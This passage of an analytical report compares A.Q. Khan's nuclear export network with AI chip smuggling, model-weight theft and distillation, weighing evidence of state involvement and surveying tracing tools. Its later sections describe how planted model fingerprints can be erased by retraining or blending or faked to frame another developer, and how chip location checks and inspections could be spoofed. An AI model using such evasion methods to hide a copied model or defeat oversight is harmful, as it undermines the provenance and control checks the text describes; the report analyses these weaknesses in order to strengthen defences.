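Tertrais also argues that if the exports had been a consistent state policy, the PAEC should have been involved, and it does not seem to have been.

Libya is a fairer test of whether the Pakistani state was behind the exports than it first appears, because it wanted plutonium technology as well as centrifuges, and plutonium was the PAEC's speciality. In the late 1980s Libya negotiated for a pilot plant to extract plutonium from spent fuel, but it used an intermediary who had also helped with its chemical weapons, rather than Khan, and the designs were of German origin. A Pakistani government that had decided to arm Libya could have offered the PAEC's help. Official cooperation with Iran also looked different from Khan's sales. Two state bodies signed the PAEC's one known agreement with Iran, which covered training, whereas Khan's associates sold Iran centrifuge designs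 in a Dubai hotel room.

The PAEC's absence is evidence against a policy of the whole leadership, but hardly any evidence against the approval of one powerful man. KRL made the centrifuges, so anyone who wanted to export them would have gone to KRL. A general doing a private deal with Khan would not have told the PAEC, Khan's bitterest rival.

### Musharraf and Khan, 1998–2001

Musharraf's defence is that he suspected Khan, investigated him and removed him. This is probably true in outline, because others describe much the same steps. According to Tertrais, ISI looked into Khan's finances in 1998 and 1999. After the coup, Musharraf asked a new anti-corruption bureau to do the same. It found unapproved transactions, but the government dropped the matter because it was too sensitive. In autumn 2000 ISI officers followed Khan to Dubai. When Musharraf asked him to explain, Khan complained about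 the surveillance, gave false excuses and kept travelling.

Musharraf adds that Khan asked permission for a chartered cargo plane to fly to Islamabad from a third country, refuelling at Zahedan in Iran in both directions. The plane was supposed to bring artillery ammunition, which did not explain the stops. Musharraf says he approved the ammunition but refused the landings in Iran, and the plane never came. By then, he writes, he was "reasonably convinced that A.Q. was up to mischief".

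Musharraf decided in 2000 to let Khan's contract at KRL lapse the following March. To avoid singling Khan out, he retired the PAEC's chairman, Ishfaq Ahmed, at the same time. He calls Ahmed a "decoy" and says he felt sorry for him. Some American officials have said they asked for Khan's removal, and both accounts could be true.

The memoir then undermines its own conclusion. Musharraf writes that neither the army nor any past government "was ever involved or had any knowledge" of Khan's proliferation, but a few pages earlier he describes a series of suspicious incidents that were reported to him as army chief. He also says that the army had kept him out of nuclear matters before 1998, so he could vouch for Zia, Beg or Karamat only on the word of his investigators. Strong suspicion is not quite knowledge, but if toleration includes choosing not to find out, whether he tolerated the exports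 depends on how hard he looked. The inquiries he and Tertrais describe followed Khan's money and travel, though counting the centrifuges at KRL would have been more relevant.

The trade continued after March 2001 because, Musharraf says, he thought Khan could do nothing without KRL. "I was wrong," he writes, and Khan seems to have worked harder than ever through Dubai. By March 2002, British and American intelligence had concluded that Khan had moved his base out of Pakistan and set up production in Malaysia, according to Dawn. Moving production abroad accounts for the parts that went to Libya, but not for Khan's freedom to travel, since he still lived in Islamabad and held the rank of a federal minister. Tertrais thinks the government let him go on because he controlled access to the import network, which Pakistan's own programme still needed.

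After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration drew up a list of demands for Pakistan and briefly debated whether to include A.Q. Khan, but decided it could not push Musharraf any further. Feroz Khan, then an officer in the Strategic Plans Division, later said that such a demand would have met with "a positive response". This is more damaging to Pakistan than to the Americans, whom he presumably meant to criticize, because a government that would have acted against A.Q. Khan at Washington's request could have acted without being asked.

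When Tenet showed him the drawings in 2003, Musharraf reportedly said, "I'm going to kill that son of a bitch." The story comes from James Lawler, a former CIA officer who led operations against the network, in Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025). But Lawler cannot have heard it himself, because Tenet and Musharraf met without even a note-taker, according to Dawn's *Tenet showed nuclear blueprints to Musharraf* (2007). Musharraf may well have been furious, but that would not show he was unaware of the exports, because a president who had been caught would also have been furious.

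### The published verdicts

Feroz Khan and Simon Henderson take opposite positions on whether A.Q. Khan acted on his own. In *Eating Grass*, Feroz Khan accepts that the state sanctioned the import network but says that A.Q. Khan built the export business without official approval, out of greed and hubris, and that its reach "shocked" the authorities. Feroz Khan's sources included Beg, Musharraf and the head of the Strategic Plans Division, but he did not interview A.Q. Khan. Krepon calls the book semi-official and is "not entirely convinced" that nobody sanctioned the transfers to Iran under Beg. His doubt carries some weight because he was a friend of Feroz Khan and had worked closely with him for years.

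Henderson, as Tertrais summarises him, argues that Pakistan's government followed two strategies in turn. It first bartered with China for bomb material and a design, and with North Korea for missiles. It then used exports to Muslim states to blackmail the United States. The barter claim is persuasive for China and possible for North Korea. The blackmail claim has a serious problem, because a government can't use exports as blackmail while hiding them. Beg's threat to Rowen in 1990 would fit this account, but the sales to Iran and Libya stayed hidden for years, and their exposure only harmed Pakistan.

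Most other writers answer the question separately for each customer. Fitzpatrick told Dawn that Beg had encouraged sales, but that his team had not found that Pakistan sold technology to raise money for its nuclear programme. Corera thinks Khan was mostly a lone actor but that officials had "a pretty good idea" of the trade with North Korea. Hassan Abbas, a former Pakistani police officer, worked on the Khan investigation before he became a scholar. According to *The Paradoxical State*, Open's review of his book on the Pakistani bomb, he blames Beg and like-minded officers for the early dealings with Iran. He thinks Khan acted alone in the mid-1990s, when Iran and Pakistan were backing opposite sides in Afghanistan and the army had no reason to help.

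| Customer | Tertrais | Abbas | Fitzpatrick | Where the evidence points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, to 1991 | Most leaders knew; Beg and Ghulam Ishaq Khan encouraged it | Beg and others favoured it | Beg encouraged sales | Beg wanted a deal, but nobody has tied him to a delivery |
| Iran, 1993–96 | Leaders knew | Khan alone | Open to debate | Khan's initiative, with toleration or negligence above him |
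| North Korea | Perhaps state policy; unclear | State barter in 1994, Khan alone from the late 1990s | Open to debate | Perhaps one general's approval; near-toleration in 2000 |
| Libya | Probably Khan alone | Khan alone | Almost entirely private | Khan alone, with negligence over what left Pakistan |
| Iraq (offer only) | Probably Khan alone | No verdict | Private, on thin evidence | Khan alone, if the offer was genuine |

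Abbas is more convincing than Tertrais on Iran in the mid-1990s, since those deliveries look like traders selling off stock. His view of North Korea is harder to accept. He dates the state-approved barter to 1994, before any centrifuge is known to have gone to North Korea, and says Khan acted alone in the years when, by Khan's own account, Karamat was approving the shipments.

The agreement about Libya is impressive, but less so than the number of authors suggests, because they all draw on the IAEA, Tahir and Musharraf's investigators. Some of them also worked together. Feroz Khan was one of Clary's thesis advisers, and Clary later disclosed that he had accompanied Feroz Khan to early interviews for *Eating Grass*. Mansoor Ahmed, who later wrote his own history of the Pakistani programme, helped with research for the same book. Their conclusions may still be right, but the authors should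 not count as independent sources.

### How much the pardon proves

Many people base their opinion of the affair on the pardon. To work out how much the pardon can prove, we can consider one deal, Libya's order for thousands of P-2 centrifuges, which Tertrais dates to 2000. We start by assuming that Musharraf's government was as likely to have approved the deal as not.

A government that had approved the order would almost certainly have pardoned Khan (say, a 90% chance), because a trial could have exposed its approval. But a government that had not approved it would probably have pardoned him too (say, 75%), to avoid trying a national hero and naming Pakistan's suppliers in court. If the probability of approval was 50% before considering the pardon, the pardon raises it to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.75), or about 55%. These numbers are invented. The pardon is strong evidence of approval only if an innocent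 Musharraf would have put Khan on trial.

Other facts separate the two possibilities better. Each row of the table starts again from 50%, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Fact | If the government approved | If it did not | Probability of approval becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musharraf pardoned Khan | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Private workshops abroad made the parts | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Musharraf removed Khan from KRL in March 2001 | 20% | 50% | 29% |
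| Hypothetical: a general's signed approval comes to light | 30% | 1% | 97% |

The workshops are some evidence that Khan acted on his own, since a government with its own centrifuge plant had less need of a factory in Malaysia, though it might have wanted one for deniability. So is his removal, which would have been an odd way for the government to treat the man running a deal it wanted.

These results cannot simply be multiplied together. Khan needed the workshops more once he had lost KRL, so the two facts overlap. The same mistake is easier to make with the evidence against Musharraf. The pardon, the televised confession and the refusal to let foreigners question Khan could all follow from a single decision to close the matter. If so, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than the pardon alone. If they were independent and each multiplied the odds of approval by 1.2, they would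 together raise its probability from 50% to 63%.

The sums also leave out the possibility that the government knew about the order and let it run. The foreign workshops and the pardon fit that case as well as one in which the government knew nothing. A warning to the government with a known date would distinguish the two, and the most useful one would be whatever ISI's officers reported when they came back from Dubai in autumn 2000.

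Finding a signed approval would nearly settle the question. If inspectors instead read every record at KRL and found none, the probability of approval would fall only from 50% to about 41% on the figures in the table, because most people who approve a smuggling operation don't sign for it.

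## What do recent cases of chip smuggling and model theft show?

Prosecutors of AI chip smugglers have much better evidence than Khan's investigators had. They have invoices, chat messages, bank transfers and, in one case, camera footage of a man using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between servers. But they have not published an order from a government in any of these cases.

Khan's exports raised doubts about the government whose technology had left, but chip smuggling raises doubts about the government receiving it, since hardly anyone thinks that Washington secretly sends banned chips to China. China might benefit from a leak because its agencies or companies obtain the technology. It might also know of the trade and tolerate it, or have ordered it. Tolerance would be a less serious charge against China than against Pakistan's leaders, who had power over the laboratory that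 was selling. The export controls on chips are American law, and China has never agreed to enforce them.

### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution concerns servers, the computers that house AI chips in data centres, made by the California company Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, the manager of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped them to Taiwan and then to that company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. At least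 $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

The defendants allegedly had to deceive Super Micro as well as the government. Prosecutors say they forged records to get the orders past the manufacturer's compliance staff and set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to count. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that auditors counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, and that one auditor was allegedly lodging with a buyer. The Commerce Department did its own inspection that December. Sun and another broker allegedly relabelled the dummies the day before, and Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

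Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes adds that he must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. Khan, by contrast, kept his pardon by staying silent. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say Chang is still at large in Taiwan. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

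If the allegations are true, Super Micro itself falls closest to concealment on the scale of involvement. But Liaw sat on its board, and a compliance team is badly placed to police a founder, much as KRL's guards were with Khan. Prosecutors describe the buyers only as "customers in China" and say that the defendants wanted sales revenue. They do not allege that any Chinese official took part.

### Smaller networks and their customers

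Prosecutors describe similar methods in other cases. In Florida, the supposed buyer was a property company that had never completed a deal. The group exported 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips before law enforcement stopped two further shipments, according to the US Department of Justice. Fortune (2025) reported that the four people arrested included the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips. In Houston, prosecutors say Nvidia's markings were replaced at a warehouse with the labels of a brand that did not exist. After American officials detained a shipment, Yuan, a defendant in that case, allegedly discussed what to tell them about the final customer, according to the US Department of Justice.

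Taiwan charged nine people in a chip-smuggling case in August 2026, including a senior manager at Nvidia whom prosecutors called the "central figure". It was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

| Case | Alleged goods | Alleged method | How officials describe the Chinese side |
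|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | Servers worth about $2.5 billion | Front buyer, unmarked boxes, dummy servers | "Customers in China" |
| Greg Lui, California | Servers worth more than $300 million | False papers; shipment through Malaysia and Singapore | An FBI official named "the Chinese government" |
| Four defendants, Florida | 400 A100 chips sent; ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips stopped | Property company as buyer | More than $3.89 million wired from China |
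| Yuan, Gong and others, Houston | Nvidia chips | Invented brand name; false customer stories | Work for a Hong Kong logistics company |
| Nine defendants, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 reached China | Shipment through Japan, Indonesia and Hong Kong | Chinese customers |

Lui's is the only one of these cases in which an official publicly named the Chinese government as the customer. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, said that Lui had allegedly sold that government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology. The other officials quoted there mention only China or "adversaries". Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, describes one order of 27 servers worth about $7.6 million.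 An alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer based in China. The payments don't identify the final customer either, because Lui's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024.

Rozhavsky may know who that customer was, or he may have been speaking loosely. If he is right, the Chinese state did more than benefit from the smuggling, because an agency that pays for banned servers probably knows they were smuggled. But it could have bought them without organising the smuggling.

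Prosecutors' silence about government involvement in the other cases proves little. Smuggling is a crime whoever the buyer is, so they don't need to prove that a ministry was behind the purchase, and naming one might expose an intelligence source. There is other evidence that public bodies benefit. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes purchases by universities under American trade restrictions. Most Chinese universities are public, but a university that buys chips from a dealer has not necessarily told anyone to smuggle them.

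The amount of smuggling makes it likely that Chinese authorities at least tolerate it. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips reached China illegally in 2025, according to CNN reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). The range is wide because Epoch worked from indictments and investigative reports, which cover only discovered schemes. Culper Research, a short seller that makes money if Nvidia's share price falls, puts Chinese users' share of Nvidia's chip sales at about 20%. Even at Epoch's low estimate, Chinese officials could hardly have missed a trade that CNN calls an open secret in the industry.

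### Megaspeed and the suspicion of a state front

Suspicion of Chinese state direction is strongest in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore. Within three years it grew from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced chips, spending more than $4 billion with Nvidia. William George, who investigates trade data, told CNN it was "incredibly hard" not to see a state-sponsored network for evading American controls. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* cites the company's unusual global footprint as another reason to ask whether it is a front for the Chinese government.

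Megaspeed's fast growth and empty offices suggest that it is a front company, but not necessarily one run by the state. Chinese companies that can't buy the chips openly would pay well for a middleman, and Khan's network used Dubai companies in much the same way. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and no American court has heard a case against it.

American intelligence agencies are still trying to establish the relationship between Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, and China's Ministry of State Security, according to *US investigates Nvidia partner Megaspeed over China spy suspicions*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Two people familiar with the matter said she was probably an asset, someone who shares information, and not a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the espionage allegations, and Beijing rejects them. Even if she did pass information to the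 ministry, that would not show that the ministry planned Megaspeed's purchases, because it could have taken an interest in her on account of the business she already ran.

*Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, reports that in February 2025 the police began investigating possible false declarations over server purchases, without a request from any other country. They found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed these offences, but warned her for playing down her role at Megaspeed, and the government barred her from returning to Singapore. Megaspeed and six other people are still under investigation.

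The ministry partly blames the insufficient evidence on a lack of outside help. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore asked for information about Super Micro in 2025 and has received little. Swiss prosecutors also got little help from Washington in the Tinner case. A finding of insufficient evidence therefore does little to clear either Huang or the Chinese government.

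Singapore also says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account and punishes fraud under its own law. Khan's partners looked for countries with such gaps. A gap in America's own rules helped the chip smugglers. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries needed no licence at the time, and the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

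American officials were slow too. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Washington put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026, after criticism from lawmakers, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). A hostile observer could call that toleration, since officials had a specific suspicion and the power to act. A kinder explanation is that a criminal investigation was under way and investigators did not want to disturb it. American intelligence gave a similar reason for leaving Khan free in the Netherlands, and he went on to build Pakistan's enrichment plant.

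### What Jensen Huang told Congress

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was his first such acknowledgement, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia had called reports of smuggling schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo.

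Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). His admission of smuggling is good evidence because it embarrasses his company, but his assurance about compliance is much weaker evidence because he would have given it whether or not it was true. Khan's broadcast likewise combined a credible admission with a denial that anyone in his position would have made.

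Congress could at least question Huang under oath and follow up his answers, which no foreign investigator could do with Khan, but the questioning produced little detail. Two days before the hearing, House lawmakers questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. He said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, or about one such answer per page of the transcript, according to the committees' count in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The count is consistent with either evasion or ignorance of individual sales.

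The senators asked about Nvidia and their own government. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, promised to find out "who knew what and when they knew it". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profits before security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's admission shows that the smuggling happens, but the head of a chip company is unlikely to know whether Beijing directs it.

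### The Google engineer and economic espionage

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. The files did not include model weights. He pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. During this period he was also working with a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company in China. When he travelled there in December 2023, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work in the United States.

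In March 2024, prosecutors charged him only with stealing trade secrets. In February 2025, they divided the stolen material into seven categories and charged him with both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

Ordinary trade secret theft and economic espionage involve the same act but a different state of mind. For trade secret theft, which carries up to ten years in prison, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. For economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years, they must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality". Foreign instrumentalities include companies and institutions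 that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors.

To prove this, prosecutors relied largely on Ding's own plans. In 2023 he had applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, which rewards people who bring expertise to China. He wrote that he wanted to help China develop computing infrastructure that matched the international level. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled organisations with an AI supercomputer and chip design.

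The verdict therefore establishes what Ding intended, and he could be guilty even if nobody in Beijing had asked for the files or known of them. The talent plan does connect the state to the case, because a government that advertises rewards for foreign expertise will attract some people who bring stolen expertise. Such plans also attract many people who break no law. Khan wrote to Bhutto in 1974 to offer what he had learned at Urenco, and Pakistan became involved when it accepted and gave him a laboratory. Prosecutors did not need to show that China had done anything comparable for Ding.

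The case of Xu Yanjun, by contrast, included evidence of state direction. In 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring to commit economic espionage against American aviation companies. He had cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation, and Belgian police arrested him when he traveled there to meet the man. Because Xu worked for the ministry, nobody had to trace an order from the thief back to the state.

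### Accusations of distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, requires even less access than Ding had, because a customer account may be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, and neither offers its service in China.

The accusations became prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones. OpenAI said it had evidence of distillation, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the evidence "substantial", but neither published it. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had used third-party services to hide the source of their requests.

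Anthropic published more specific allegations that month, accusing three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and from data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

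Outsiders can't check these figures, because Anthropic holds the logs. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and has campaigned for tighter export controls, so it benefits from the accusations. But it named the companies and gave numbers for each, which makes its claims easier to rebut than OpenAI's first remarks. If its account is accurate, the evidence points to the developers' own staff.

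In material published with its *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI. It said that the underlying model had learned from web pages, many of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, since such text is common online, and it may explain why a Chinese model sometimes sounds like ChatGPT. It would not explain the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleged five months later.

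The US government made the accusation official in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said organisations based mainly in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's embassy rejected the accusation.

Anthropic said that DeepSeek's questions included requests for censorship-safe ways to answer politically sensitive queries. This is weak evidence of state involvement, because Chinese rules require public chatbots to respect official limits on speech, and a private company would want such answers without any instruction. The Chinese state probably benefits from distillation, as any government benefits when its companies improve, but the accusers have published no sign that the state ordered it.

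Whether China tolerates distillation depends partly on when it learned of the practice. Beijing has had a formal American warning since April 2026 at the latest, and it has enough power over its AI companies to investigate them. If the accusations are true and it has done nothing, it is tolerating the practice. But Beijing disputes the facts, and it is not clear that China has a duty to stop its companies from breaking an American company's terms of service.

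### What spreads lawfully

Much of the same technology reaches China legally. In December 2025 the US government began allowing Nvidia to sell less powerful chips there under licence, and takes a quarter of the revenue. The licensed chips include the H200, which also appears in the Super Micro indictment and in the shipment that agents stopped in Florida. An H200 in a Beijing data centre in 2026 could therefore have been lawfully imported or smuggled. Anyone counting Nvidia chips in China to measure smuggling would have to subtract the licensed sales first.

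Chinese developers can also rent computing power abroad. Scott told the Senate hearing that some had remotely accessed advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and he grouped the practice with smuggling. The chips never enter China, so controls on shipments alone would not stop it.

Models with openly released weights are the clearest example of lawful spread, because their makers let anyone download them. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets others distil it. Meta also released its Llama models openly, but with conditions. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta's terms prohibited this use, but the researchers could get the weights without stealing them.

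## What evidence could link leaked models or smuggled chips to a government?

To link a leak to a government, investigators have to establish whose technology it is (origin), how it travelled (path), who moved it (actor) and who approved the move (authority). Evidence for one of these rarely settles the next. For example, a serial number can prove that a chip came from a particular data centre without showing who removed it.

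In Khan's case, the hardware let foreign investigators identify the origin of the design and the route through Dubai within about a year of the inspectors' first look at Iran's centrifuges. Khan had also confessed by then. More than twenty years later, writers still disagree about who authorised his exports.

Smuggled chips would probably follow the same pattern, but even the origin of a leaked model could be hard to prove. A centrifuge picks up traces of the places it has been, but model weights can be copied exactly, so the owner still has the original and the copy doesn't show where it has been. Whoever has the copy can run it on private servers that inspectors don't see.

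| Tool | Step it mainly serves | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip serial numbers and ownership registers | Origin, path | Numbers in use; central register only proposed |
| Location verification | Path | Early use on some chips |
| Data-centre inspection | Path | In use, but open to staging |
| Model fingerprints and watermarks | Origin | Research tests, mostly on small models |
| Statistical signs of distillation | Origin | Research tests, with a few results on real models |
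| Access logs for weights | Path, actor | Common, but the developer holds them |
| Payment records | Actor, sometimes authority | Long established |
| Intercepted communications | Actor, authority | Long established, but often secret |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Actor, authority | Long established elsewhere, untried in an AI agreement |

### Tracing chips

Every advanced AI chip has a serial number, and recent ones also contain a secret cryptographic key. By signing a message with that key, a chip can prove which chip it is, a process that engineers call attestation. Neither feature helps much unless somebody has recorded who owns the chip. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told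 Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a central register of chip serial numbers and owners. The Commerce Department's existing records add up past shipments but do not show which chips are at a site today. With a register, investigators could look up a smuggled chip's last recorded owner and start there. But the register would miss resales abroad unless foreign dealers and governments cooperated, so it might lead only to the last owner who had reported honestly.

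A register would also let inspectors check a data centre by sampling. Suppose a fifth of the chips registered at a site are missing and inspectors ask to see 20 chosen at random by serial number. The chance that all 20 are there is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. If only one chip in a hundred is missing, inspectors need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

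This arithmetic works only if the chips are what their labels say, and the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly put copied labels on dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment works, look for tampered stickers and confirm a sample of the chips by attestation. They also suggest requiring owners to send specific chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which leaves little time to fly one back from China. An international agreement would need a more neutral collection point. Video inspection is cheaper, but a cheat could replace the live feed with a synthetic one, so the auditor has to ask staff to do things nobody could have prepared for.

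Inspections of declared sites could also miss chips that a government never declared. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared facilities, which is partly why the agency missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s.

Location verification can show that a chip is no longer where it should be. In the most developed version, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow the area. A smuggler who adds delay only makes the chip's position less certain. Making a chip seem closer is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private lines could do it if the estimate assumes ordinary internet speeds,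 and that an adversary could take over the trusted servers.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. The method also cannot show who is using a chip, so it would miss Chinese developers who rent computing power abroad. Even so, of the five kinds of location check that CSET assessed, only this one and physical inspection met its standards. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this method did. Feldgoise describes the results as leads for investigators, which is fair, because a reply from the wrong country shows that a chip has moved but not who moved it.

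Researchers disagreed until recently about how soon the method would be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think it could be in place in about one. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The industry's trade association called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but a congressman co-sponsoring the bill says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

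A later announcement from Nvidia lends some support to the congressman's view. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which checks the identity and location of equipment and already monitors more than 100,000 chips. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports the tool relies on work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations. That excludes the H200, an older chip that features in several smuggling cases.

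All of this depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, but someone with physical access might extract it, as Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A computer in Malaysia could then answer location checks in place of a chip in Shanghai. They propose identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead, and in small tests their method re-identified up to 100% of the chips.

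Location checks do not work while a chip is in a box, so investigators may do better with older methods, such as tracking devices, during shipping. According to OODA Loop's *Nvidia*, Reuters reported in 2025, citing anonymous sources, that American authorities had hidden trackers in shipments of AI servers. A tracker in the packaging would stop being useful once smugglers repacked the servers, as they allegedly did in the Taiwan and New York cases.

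### Tracing models

Investigators can identify a copied model only by comparing it with the original. For example, the developer can plant a fingerprint in advance by training the model to give a strange answer to a strange, secret prompt. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it is probably a copy.

A thief can try to remove the fingerprint by training the model further. *KinGuard* (2026) tested this on small open models. Two passes through ordinary training data erased one kind of planted fingerprint and made another unreliable. Blending the model with a different one quickly erased both. The paper's own method survived nearly intact. Thieves can also store the weights at lower precision or cut some of them out. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says developers need to test fingerprints against all these changes.

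Other methods need no preparation, because they measure patterns already in the weights or in the model's internal calculations. Further training can blur these patterns too. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), extensive retraining clearly weakened two weight-based fingerprints, but the paper's new method, which follows the calculations, still found an almost perfect match.

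Someone might also fake a fingerprint to frame another developer or country. *SELF* (2025) tried to alter a Llama 2 model so that its natural fingerprint resembled that of Qwen, an unrelated Chinese model. The attacks badly damaged the model's performance and moved the fingerprint only slightly. A planted fingerprint would be easier to fake, because anyone who learned the secret prompt and answer could train another model on them.

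These results are encouraging, but each paper tested its own method, often on models with seven billion weights, which are very small by current standards. None tested its method against a government's engineers working for months to hide a theft. Most methods based on the weights also require the suspect model's weights, which a government that had stolen a model would be very unlikely to publish.

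Distillation is harder to trace, because the new model has its own weights and has only learned from the original's answers. The original's developer can prepare for this by watermarking the text it produces. For each word the model writes, a secret key divides the possible choices into two halves, and the software slightly favours one of them. In a passage of 200 words, chance alone would put about 100 in the favoured half. The probability of 140 or more landing there by chance is less than one in ten million.

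A model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the watermark. According to *Watermark Basins* (2026), researchers first showed this effect in 2020 and could detect it even when they had marked only 1% of the training data. Later work found a similar effect in language models. It is still unclear how well it survives further training.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found a way to identify the source of a distilled model without a watermark, provided they also had an earlier version of the suspect. They measured how badly each version predicted the answers of several possible "teachers", the models it might have learned from. The score for each teacher is

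score = L(earlier) − L(later),

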